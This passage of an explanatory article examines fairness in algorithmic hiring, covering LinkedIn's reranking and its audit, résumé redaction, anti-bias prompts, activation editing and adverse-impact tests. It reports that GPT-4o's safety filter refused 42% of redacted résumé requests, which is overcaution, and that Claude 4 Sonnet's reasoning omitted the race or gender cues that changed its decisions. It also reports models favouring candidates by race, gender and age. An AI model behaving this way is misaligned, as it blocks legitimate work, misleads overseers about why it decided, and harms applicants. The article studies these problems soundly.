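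| 4 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Man, 0.90 | Higher score |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Woman, 0.80 | Women are below their minimum |

Ranking by score alone would put four men before the first woman. DetGreedy moves her from fifth place to third and moves the man who scored 0.88 from fourth to sixth. Two of the first five people are then women, exactly 40%, but a recruiter who stops after two profiles still sees only men.

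When the men score higher, as here, the method ranks each woman as low as the minimum allows. If 10% of the pool are women, the first woman could rank tenth without breaking the rule.

LinkedIn's engineers had practical reasons for correcting the finished list. Their models change often, and other software alters the list after the model has run, for example by removing people who already work for the recruiter's company. Removing gender from the training data is also difficult, because other details in a profile can indicate a person's gender.

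### Skew and minimum skew

Geyik and colleagues measure the result by skew, the logarithm of a group's share of the top results divided by its target share:

skew at *k* = ln(share of the first *k* places ÷ target share)

A group's skew is zero when it has its target number of places and negative when it has fewer. Half the target gives −0.69, and double gives 0.69. Minimum skew is the lowest skew of any group. It can't be positive, because if one group has more than its target, another must have less.

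In the paper's example, a pool contains 32,000 men and 48,000 women, so the target is 40% men and 60% women. If the first 100 places go to 20 men and 80 women, the women's skew is ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 and the men's is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69, which is the minimum skew. The paper gives the men's skew as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5, although it defines skew with the natural logarithm.

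A list can follow the rule at every place and still have a strongly negative skew near the top. In the five-place example, women's skew is zero after five places but ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47 after four. After two places it has no finite value, because women's share is zero.

### LinkedIn's own results

Over three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the reordered results to a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users. The share of searches that met every group's minimum at every place in the list rose from 33% to 95%. Average minimum skew in the first 100 places moved from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, this means the worse-off group went from about 77% of its target number of places to 99%. If the engineers used base-10 logarithms, as in their example, the group started at about 55%.

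Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted showed a statistically significant change, so by this measure recruiters lost little from the reordering. LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide. The published results don't break the messages down by gender, so it is unclear whether recruiters wrote to more women or only saw more of them.

### The outside audit

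For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches without LinkedIn's knowledge. Forty searches were for job titles in the New York area. The other 38 used detailed criteria based on real job advertisements, which narrowed the results enough that the researchers could collect nearly the whole list and use its gender mix as the target.

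In nearly every detailed search they examined, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, which make up one page of results. Most of the gap was gone after about place 75, but that does little to help the women ranked lower, since recruiters start at the top and may never reach the third page.

Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts its lists by gender. But a gap also shrinks when the part of the list being measured includes most of the candidates. Six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 candidates, and one returned 111. The first 100 of 111 people will have nearly the same gender mix as the whole group, however they are ordered.

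The researchers also tested whether average minimum skew matched the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. They used 72 searches for this, many of them repeated over several days:

| Places counted | Average minimum skew | Equivalent share of target |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four figures are significantly below −0.011. The last is closer to LinkedIn's 2018 result without reordering than to its result with it.

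Minimum skew uses whichever group is worse off in each search, so chance variation always pushes its average below zero. These averages therefore don't mean that women got only 70% of their share of the first page. Suppose the target is 10 women in the first 25 places, and half of all searches return 12 women and the other half return 8. Women are on target overall, but men are below target in the first kind of search, with a skew of ln(13/15) = −0.14, and women are below target in the second, with a skew of ln(8/10) = −0.22. The average minimum skew is −0.18.

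Women's own skew, a more informative measure, averaged −0.25 in the first 25 places for job-title searches and −0.14 for detailed ones, compared with −0.11 when Behzad and colleagues put the candidates in random order. By place 100, it averaged −0.10 and −0.09, compared with −0.07 for a random order. Women therefore did worse than chance on the first page of job-title searches, but the evidence from the detailed searches is weaker.

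A stronger sign comes from the 12 searches in which fewer than 1% of the candidates were hidden from the researchers. Women consistently had the lower skew in these searches, whereas by chance alone, each gender should have the lower skew about equally often. Rounding doesn't explain the shortfall, since it remained near the top of the list after the researchers subtracted the part that no ordering could avoid.

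The audit is better evidence that the lists did not closely follow the published rule. With a target of 40% women, DetGreedy would put exactly ten women in the first 25 places, while a random order would usually be much further from the target. The skew also jumped near places 25, 50 and 75, where one page ends and the next begins, so LinkedIn may be adjusting the list page by page.

Several things could explain why the audit's results differ from LinkedIn's. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. Its own test covered real searches by recruiters around the world, while the audit used searches that the researchers designed and ran from New York. The researchers also had to use Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder. If LinkedIn balances the full list before hiding those details, the visible part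 could be unbalanced. This is less likely in the 12 nearly complete searches, but those were mostly for technology jobs.

### Who stays near the top

A list can have the right number of women every day while the women on it change. Behzad and colleagues repeated many searches on five consecutive days and measured turnover, the share of a group's members in the top places on one day who were missing on a later day.

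In the job-title searches, an average of 81% of the women in the first 25 places were no longer there four days later, compared with 73% of the men. Across the searches with enough data, women's turnover was about seven percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 places and four points higher in the first 50, with no significant difference in the first 75 or 100.

The researchers couldn't tell whether people disappeared because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reshuffled the list. Higher turnover may put more women on the first page over time, but each has less time there for a recruiter to notice her. The floor and ceiling rule doesn't affect turnover, because it applies to the number of women, regardless of who they are.

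### Estimating gender and race

An auditor who can't ask candidates their gender or race has to estimate it. Behzad and colleagues inferred gender from first names, mainly using US Social Security records. Two of them also labelled 5,700 profiles by hand from full names and photos, and their labels matched the automatic ones 95% of the time.

Race was much harder to infer. Software that predicted it from first and last names agreed with the human annotators only 65.5% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other in 82% of cases. Reducing the categories to non-Hispanic White and everyone else raised the software's agreement with the annotators to 72%.

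Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller. Suppose a group makes up 40% of a pool but 30% of the first 100 places, so it has 75% of its target. If 5% of the group's members and 5% of everyone else are mislabelled, an auditor will count 41% in the pool and 32% at the top, which is 78% of the target. If the error rate is 28%, the counts are 45.6% and 41.2%, and the group appears to have 90% of its target. Such errors would hide part of a gender gap rather than create one. They could also hide a pattern by race, so the audit's failure to find a consistent one is weak evidence that none existed.

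LinkedIn has a similar problem, since only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity. For its own measurements, it combines their answers with a method that estimates race from surname and location. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White, and Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in a certain area. The odds that someone with that surname who lives there is Black rise from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of about 56%.

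LinkedIn adds up these probabilities without assigning anyone a race, then discards the individual estimates. A hundred people like this one would count as 56 Black and 44 White members, whereas giving each person the more likely label would count all hundred as Black. Behzad and colleagues could not use this method because they did not have the candidates' locations.

### Equal treatment and equal representation

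LinkedIn's later policy separates equal treatment by a model from wider equity goals for the product. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, define equal treatment in rankings as predictive parity. People with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

*Y* ⊥ *A* | *Ŷ*

Here *Y* is the outcome, *A* the group and *Ŷ* the score. The formula means that once you know the score, also knowing the group doesn't help you predict the outcome. If 10% of men with a certain score reply to recruiters but 13% of women with that score do, the model underrates women, and LinkedIn would need to raise their scores.

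The idea comes from an economic test for discrimination by employers. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, show why the test can't rely on group averages. Imagine an employer who hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of doing well. In one group, two of the people hired have a 60% chance, one has 80% and one has 100%, for an average of 75%. In another group, four have a 60% chance, five have 80% and three have 100%, for an average of 78%. The averages differ even though the employer applied the same standard to both groups. Comparing the people who only just qualified would show this, because they have a 60% chance in both groups.

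Predictive parity can favour men. Yu and Saint-Jacques tested an old version of InstaJob, which notifies LinkedIn members of new jobs. Men who received notifications were more likely than women with similar scores to apply and attract a recruiter's attention. Correcting the scores would have sent more notifications to men and fewer to women, and raised the total of these outcomes by almost 1%.

In People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles, women instead had better outcomes than men with the same score, and the parity gap was 13.3%. The best correction that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found without using gender left a gap of 10.7%. Adjusting the scores separately for women and men closed the gap in tests on past data. In a live test, the adjusted version also increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%.

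Predictive parity and DetGreedy can produce different lists. If the scores in the five-place example are accurate, parity leaves four men at the top. If the model underrates both women by 0.06, parity raises their scores to 0.91 and 0.86, which puts the first woman third and the second sixth. DetGreedy puts them third and fifth in either case, because it ensures representation without checking whether the scores are accurate.

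Geyik and colleagues presented their method as a form of equal opportunity, assuming that everyone who meets the search criteria is qualified, but Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues class it as an equity measure. They disagree about what a difference in score means among people who all meet the criteria. If a man who scores 0.90 really is a better candidate than a woman who scores 0.85, reordering them gives up some quality for representation. If the difference mostly reflects who tends to answer messages, reordering them gives up much less ability.

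Predictive parity can also miss bias, because the outcome includes other people's preferences. In the earlier example, the bonus the model learned to give people from a famous employer came entirely from recruiters' choices, yet the model would pass a parity test comparing people who had worked there with people who hadn't. Yu and Saint-Jacques call such preferences human bias and recommend changing the product to address them, for example by drawing attention away from names and photos.

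Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that parity can preserve the status quo. If members of a group have rarely used the platform, the model may give all of them low scores, including those who would do well. They suggest using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show promising people the model has too little data about. LinkedIn also has "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when a search returns few women and suggest broader criteria. Behzad and colleagues never saw one in their searches.

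### What reordering leaves in place

DetGreedy takes its target from the retrieved pool, so it can't correct for people missing from that pool. Suppose 600 men and 400 women could do a job, but the recruiter asks for ten years of experience without a break, and only 500 of the men and 200 of the women qualify. The target for women falls from 40% to 29%, and the minimum number of women in the first 25 places falls from ten to seven. The list can have almost no skew even though the search has excluded half the women who could do the job.

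An audit that uses the same pool as its benchmark will also miss this. For the job-title searches, Behzad and colleagues also used women's national share of each occupation as a benchmark. The gaps were markedly larger, though New York's workforce may differ from the national one.

Balancing a list by gender also doesn't balance it by age or race. Geyik and colleagues' method can handle combinations of these traits, but two genders and three age groups already make six groups. They proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups if there are enough candidates in each. With four or more, two groups can need the same place, and one will miss its minimum. Another of their algorithms avoids this by revising earlier places, but in simulations it was worse at keeping high-scoring candidates near the top.

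DetGreedy keeps candidates of each gender in the order of their scores, so the model's hiring norms still determine which women benefit. In this example, DetGreedy guarantees third place to either the woman with 0.85 or the woman with 0.80. Suppose the first owes 0.06 of her score to a famous former employer. Without that bonus she would have 0.79, and the other woman would take third place.

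## Changing the inputs, the instructions or the model

Reordering a finished list doesn't change how the model judges candidates. An employer can also intervene earlier by deleting details from résumés, telling the model what to ignore, or changing the model itself. These corrections can shrink the gap between two groups, but someone still has to decide what the model should favor instead.

### Removing names, schools and dates

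Removing names is almost certain to close a score gap in a paired-résumé audit, because the copies of each résumé differ only in the name. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, rate 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under 12 women's and 12 men's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher out of 10, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of this gap. The result confirms that the redaction software found the names, but removing them may not work as well on real résumés, because women's and men's differ in other ways too.

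When the redaction software replaced each name with a placeholder, GPT-4o's safety filter refused 42% of the requests. If an employer's system treated a missing score as a low one, it would reject applicants because the software had removed their names.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how much real résumés reveal about an applicant's gender. They started with 709,000 applications to eight US technology firms and matched men and women with similar skills, degrees and experience, which left 348,000 résumés. They trained models to predict each applicant's gender while removing more and more of the text. An AUC of 0.5 means the predictions were no better than chance.

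| Removed from the résumés | Type of model | AUC for guessing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same details | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.54 |

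The language model recovered more from the same text than the word counts did. It associated "forklift" and "sergeant" with men, and "receptionist" and "preschool" with women. The results in the last two rows may also be too optimistic, because the researchers tested the existing model on the shortened résumés, and a model trained on the shortened text might have found other clues.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback. Deleting words did not reduce its accuracy until the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, but further deletions did. Some of the deleted words may have described useful skills. But if recruiters had favoured one gender, a model that can't predict gender should also match their decisions less often, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from removing that bias.

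Applicants who use a language model to write their résumés can unknowingly add clues to their gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 names for each. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still guess the gender of the original name, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. It was almost impossible to guess whether the name was German or Turkish. Applicants can avoid the problem by leaving their name out of the prompt and adding it afterwards.

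A model can guess an applicant's background without acting on the guess. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore to 100 anonymous résumés. The models they tested identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. When 18 models compared each version with the original résumé, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually did best, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst.

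Tan and colleagues concluded that languages were the main clue to ethnicity, but they always removed languages last, so they never tested the other clues on résumés without languages. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) did this with 620 Australian résumés that listed only English. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time from community work and interests. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. Yet any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates' scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted everyone, so the yes-or-no test could hardly have found a difference.

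Because the two studies used different groups, clues and models, they don't establish how often such clues affect decisions. They show that an employer should test the decisions directly, since the number of clues left in a résumé is a poor measure of their effect.

Redacting names also leaves gendered wording in place. When names, titles and pronouns detectably affected the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women. Wording accounted for the rest.

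Schools can also reveal race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Deleting the school's name removes this clue and any prestige bonus. It also removes whatever the school reveals about ability, but that matters little if the employer has a good work-sample test.

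Removing graduation dates would have closed the age gap in the audit by Bone and colleagues, where the date was the only sign of age. But a real résumé that lists 25 years of jobs reveals age just as clearly. An employer could replace the dates with the total years of relevant experience, capped at what the job needs. This would hide career gaps too, but it would also hide whether someone last used a skill in 2025 or 2005.

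### Scoring against a list of requirements

An employer can list the details that should count instead of deleting the ones that shouldn't. For a payroll job, the model might check whether an applicant has run a monthly payroll, knows the tax rules and has used the company's software. A fixed rule then adds up the answers. A famous former employer adds no points because it isn't on the list. A recruiter can check each answer against the résumé.

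A list helps less if the model still gives one overall score. In Chen and Xiao's study of résumé wording and layout, six small open models scored 102 invented candidates against the skills, knowledge and tasks required in 17 occupations. Rewriting the résumés without changing the evidence altered the results of 29% to 46% of the comparisons between candidates. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the candidates in a fifth of the pairs were equally competent, and a change from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a reversal. A program that matched listed phrases and added up the results made no mistakes, but only because the researchers had built the résumés from those phrases.

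Item-by-item scoring depends on the model reading each item correctly, and models vary widely in how well they notice a missing qualification. Reordering the criteria or slightly rewording them can also shift models' scores, according to studies described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring with written criteria.

A list can also contain a bad norm, such as "ten years' experience without a break", which will exclude many parents however accurately the model applies it. *Can AI Judge You?* distinguishes between interpreting a requirement and waiving it. The model can reasonably count volunteer work running a charity's payroll as payroll experience, but only someone with authority over the hiring rules should waive the requirement for an applicant who has never run a payroll.

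### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt forbidding discrimination. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked well, and Karvonen and Marks got the same result with short, generic prompts. They tried four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring, and on average the gaps between otherwise identical Black and White candidates almost disappeared.

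The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever the added details produced a gender gap, it favoured women, though it was usually smaller than the racial gap.

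Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page barely changed the results, although those passages had seemed a likely cause. The models' reasoning didn't help explain the gap either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signs of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

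The Japanese experiment also found little benefit from instructions. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, but this made no meaningful difference overall. The preference for women fell from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations in GPT-4o but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Asking for an explanation did not reliably reduce the differences between groups in the Singapore experiment either. When Tan and colleagues required a short rationale before each verdict, the average difference between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points. The difference shrank for some models and grew for others.

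An employer loses little by including an anti-bias instruction, but it should test the instruction in the exact prompt its recruiters use. A test with a generic prompt would have missed the gaps that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop open models from using race and gender at all. As Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, they found directions for race and gender in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text as the model processes it. They then neutralised these directions at every layer of the model:

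1. Run the model on texts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each entry by how much it normally varies. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model judges a résumé, move every activation *v* along *u* until it reaches the midpoint.

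They did the same for women and men. For one direction, the edit is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

where *v* · *u* is the position of the activation along the direction. Suppose the activations have only two entries, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *b* is 2. Under one name, a résumé produces the activation (5, 1), whose position is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. The edit subtracts 1.8 times *u*, which gives (3.92, −0.44). Under another name, the same résumé produces (3.8, −0.6), whose position is 1.8. The edit adds 0.2 times *u* and again gives (3.92, −0.44). The rest of the model can no longer distinguish the two copies.

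Moving activations to the midpoint is gentler than setting their position to zero, which left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The tests included ones with company details, where Mistral's racial gap had been 11 points. The edit also worked when a college was the only sign of race, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. An internal edit can neutralise even what a model infers from clues that redaction software misses because its developers didn't think of them.

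The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 percentage points, Gemma 2 lost 0.5, the larger Gemma 3 model lost 1.1, and the smaller one lost 3.7. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan (2025), who roughly halved racial bias in two small models but found that their edit worked poorly with different prompts. When Parasurama and Sedoc used word embeddings from which other researchers had removed a gender direction, the AUC for guessing gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. That test measured whether gender could still be guessed, but an edit could leave traces of gender and still keep them from affecting decisions.

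An employer needs access to a model's internals to make such an edit, which rules out most commercial models unless the developer makes the edit. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and two genders, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Neutralising race and gender would not by itself stop a model from favouring graduates or people from large firms.

### Fine-tuning on balanced or paired examples

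Fine-tuning can change a model's preferences permanently, but the choice of examples matters. Suppose recruiters advanced 12% of 1,000 men and 8% of 1,000 equally able women. The data are already balanced by gender, but a model trained on them will still learn to prefer men.

Counterfactual pairs remove the information in the name. The developer copies each résumé, gives the copy a name of the other gender and keeps the recruiter's decision as the label. Of the 2,000 résumés that now have men's names, 120 + 80 = 200 have a positive label, as do 200 of the 2,000 with women's names. Both rates are 10%, so the name no longer helps a model predict the label.

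The bias can survive in the rest of the text. Suppose half of the women, and none of the men, play netball. The positive rate is 8% for résumés that mention netball and (120 + 40) ÷ 1,500, or 10.7%, for the others. Copying the résumés under new names doesn't change these rates, so the model can still learn to penalise netball players. Parasurama and Sedoc warn about this kind of proxy in models trained on biased recruiters' decisions. To prevent this, the developer would have to change the hobby in some of the copies too, or correct the labels.

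Training that narrows one gap can also widen another. Bone and colleagues found that general post-training nearly closed the racial gap in two of the models they compared but increased the penalty for older candidates in most of them. A developer who fine-tunes a model to treat names equally should therefore also check for age and disability gaps.

Developers can also measure how far biased labels affect a fine-tuned model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts with 200 hiring cases, each presented once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The researchers add controlled amounts of gender bias to the labels and use them to train reward models, which score possible answers. They fine-tune language models on the highest-scoring answers, then test those models on new hiring cases and on film recommendations. The film recommendations can show whether bias learned from hiring examples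 spreads to an unrelated task.

### A vendor's comparison with general models

An employer can also buy a model built for hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models. All four authors work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score.

The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Every model received the same résumés with personal details removed, and the prompt for the general models included an instruction in capital letters not to be biased. A candidate counted as selected if their score was at or above the model's median score.

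| Model | AUC for predicting employers' decisions | Lowest adverse impact ratio by race |
|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only general model above the four-fifths threshold for race, and all nine fell below it for at least one combination of race and gender. Anzenberg and colleagues concluded that a well-designed model can be both more accurate and fairer.

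The accuracy test gave Match Score an advantage. Models had to predict whether a candidate reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, and Eightfold had trained Match Score, but not the general models, on earlier hiring data. If recruiters saw Match Scores when making these decisions, which the paper does not rule out, the scores also helped to determine the outcomes being predicted. The AUC therefore measures how well each model predicts employers' choices, not how well it finds people who do the job well.

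GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates, of whom it selected 59.3%, with Asian candidates, of whom it selected 76.6%. It selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.96. The groups contained different people with different careers, so even a low ratio doesn't show, as a paired-résumé audit could, that the model responded to race. The paper reports 0.906 as Match Score's lowest ratio for any combination of race and gender, but its own breakdown includes 0.897 for Native American men.

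Match Score's more even selection rates are still a useful result, since they came from real applicants. But the paper gives little detail about the safeguards Eightfold built into the model, so other developers can't tell what to copy. An independent team could make a fairer comparison by fine-tuning a general model on the same records and adding paired résumés to the test.

### Should a model copy recruiters?

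Eightfold treated employers' past decisions as the right answers. An employer who wants to do the same should first find out what its recruiters value, but asking them directly may not work, because they may not know how much weight they give to a degree or may not want to admit it.

Incentivised résumé rating gives recruiters a reason to answer honestly. They rate profiles they know are invented, and the researchers promise to recommend real candidates based on those ratings. A recruiter who pretends to value inexperienced candidates will therefore receive recommendations for inexperienced people. Unlike a paired-résumé audit, the method doesn't deceive anyone, and it produces detailed ratings instead of only callbacks.

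Hoffmann and colleagues propose giving recruiters the same synthetic profiles that Gemini rated at Malt. The same regression would recover the recruiters' weights, so the researchers could compare them with Gemini's. Gemini took off 2.25 points for having one year of experience instead of five. If recruiters took off only one point, Gemini would be too strict by their standards. The study reports no recruiter ratings yet, so it is unknown how closely Gemini's weights match theirs.

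A model that matches recruiters perfectly will also copy their prejudices. The incentive may make this more likely, because it rewards recruiters for revealing preferences they would otherwise hide. The resulting ratings are useful for measuring prejudice but dangerous as training labels. Hoffmann and colleagues leave open whether models should match human preferences at all. They suggest filtering the examples or adding a fairness goal to the training.

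An employer could keep the recruiters' weights for skills and experience and set the weights for names to zero, but prejudice can also affect the weights that remain. If recruiters penalise career gaps because they think mothers are less committed, the penalty will appear in the weight for gaps, and changing the weight for women's names won't remove it. Someone has to decide which of the recruiters' preferences are justified, because the ratings don't contain that information.

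There is also some evidence against treating managers' judgment as the standard. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues that linked managers' decisions to overrule a hiring test with shorter employee tenure. Tenure is not the same as job performance, but the result suggests that managers who overrule a test don't always improve on it.

### Should a model predict job performance?

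Training on job performance seems better, because performance is what employers are trying to predict when they hire. It has two serious problems, however.

Employers see the performance only of people they hired, which distorts comparisons between employees from different schools. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among applicants from both a famous college and an unknown one. An employer hires everyone above 50 from the famous college but only those above 90 from the unknown one. Its hires from the famous college will average 75, and those from the unknown college will average 95. A model trained on these records could learn to add 20 points for attending the unknown college, although the two groups of applicants are equally able.

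More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The employer would have to hire some applicants it would normally reject, for example by drawing lots among those near the cut-off. A cheaper option is to give every applicant a short work sample, which also provides evidence about the people the employer doesn't hire. But a coding exercise reveals little about whether someone will be a reliable colleague.

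The other problem is that performance ratings come from managers. If managers rate women 0.3 points lower than men for the same work, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will score women 0.3 points lower. Its accuracy will look excellent, because the test uses the same biased ratings. Sales figures and error rates depend less on a manager's opinion, but managers may still give some employees better clients or easier work.

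Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate is known to be better, so testing a model on them doesn't rely on recruiters' choices or managers' ratings. The pairs make a good minimum test, but they can't show whether a model should prefer an applicant with a degree or one with two more years of experience. They also don't test whether the employer's requirements are justified.

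For most employers, the safest target is probably a combination of written requirements and work samples, checked against later performance where the records are good enough. Recruiters' past choices are easier to collect, but a model trained on them cannot learn where the recruiters were wrong.

### Equal callbacks with a prestige effect

A model can treat names equally and still reward prestige. Suppose all applicants are equally able, and the model advances them at these rates:

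| Former employer | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 30% | 30% |
| Unknown | 15% | 15% |

A paired-résumé audit that changes only the applicant's name would find no gap, but listing a famous employer doubles an applicant's chances, even though it doesn't indicate their ability.

Now suppose half of the White applicants have worked for a famous firm, but only a fifth of the Black applicants have. The model advances 22.5% of White applicants and 18% of Black applicants. Legality aside, the employer could equalise the overall rates by raising every Black applicant's chance by 4.5 percentage points. The model would then advance 34.5% of Black applicants with a famous employer and 19.5% of those without one, for an overall rate of 22.5%.

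The callback gap has disappeared, but a famous former employer still adds 15 percentage points to an applicant's chance of a callback in both groups. A Black applicant from an unknown firm has a 19.5% chance, while an equally able White applicant from a famous one has a 30% chance. White applicants from unknown firms still have only a 15% chance. To find this effect, the hiring company would have to run another audit that keeps the applicant's name fixed and changes only the former employer.

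## Results in real hiring, and what the law requires

Most of the audits described so far used invented applicants or old records, so they can't show how many real people a hiring norm excludes. The best evidence from systems in actual use concerns software that uses neither language models nor professional profiles. It still helps explain what happens when many employers rely on one vendor, and what regulators would have to measure to detect it.

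### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

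Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. About 42% of applications don't get a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and nobody could read them all.

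The model isn't given anyone's school, employer or name, so the study can't measure a prestige effect. But the training label has a common weakness, because it records who already works at the company rather than how well they do the job. If a bank had hired mostly from famous universities, its model would learn how graduates of those universities play games.

### Racial gaps that pooling hides

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers also reported pooled figures and found no problem.

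Pooling results across jobs can hide large gaps, however. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The software recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. Overall, it recommends 100 of the 200 applicants in each group, so the ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 1, even though it is only 0.6 for the finance job.

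US guidelines apply to individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ and a combined selection rate *p*, the test statistic is

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

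and it has to reach 1.96 in either direction. If a model recommends 232 of 400 White applicants and 44 of 100 Black ones, the rates are 58% and 44%, the ratio is 0.76 and *z* is 2.5, so the position counts. With half as many applicants and the same rates, *z* is only 1.8 and the position doesn't count. Small positions can therefore have a serious gap that the test misses.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
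|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the top group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures include a correction for the number of positions tested. Without it, 17.6% of positions would count as disadvantaging Black applicants and 8.5% as disadvantaging Asian applicants. The test compares each group with whichever group did best, which can exaggerate gaps slightly because some group will do best by chance. This can't explain much of the result, since White applicants were the disadvantaged group in only 0.5% of positions.

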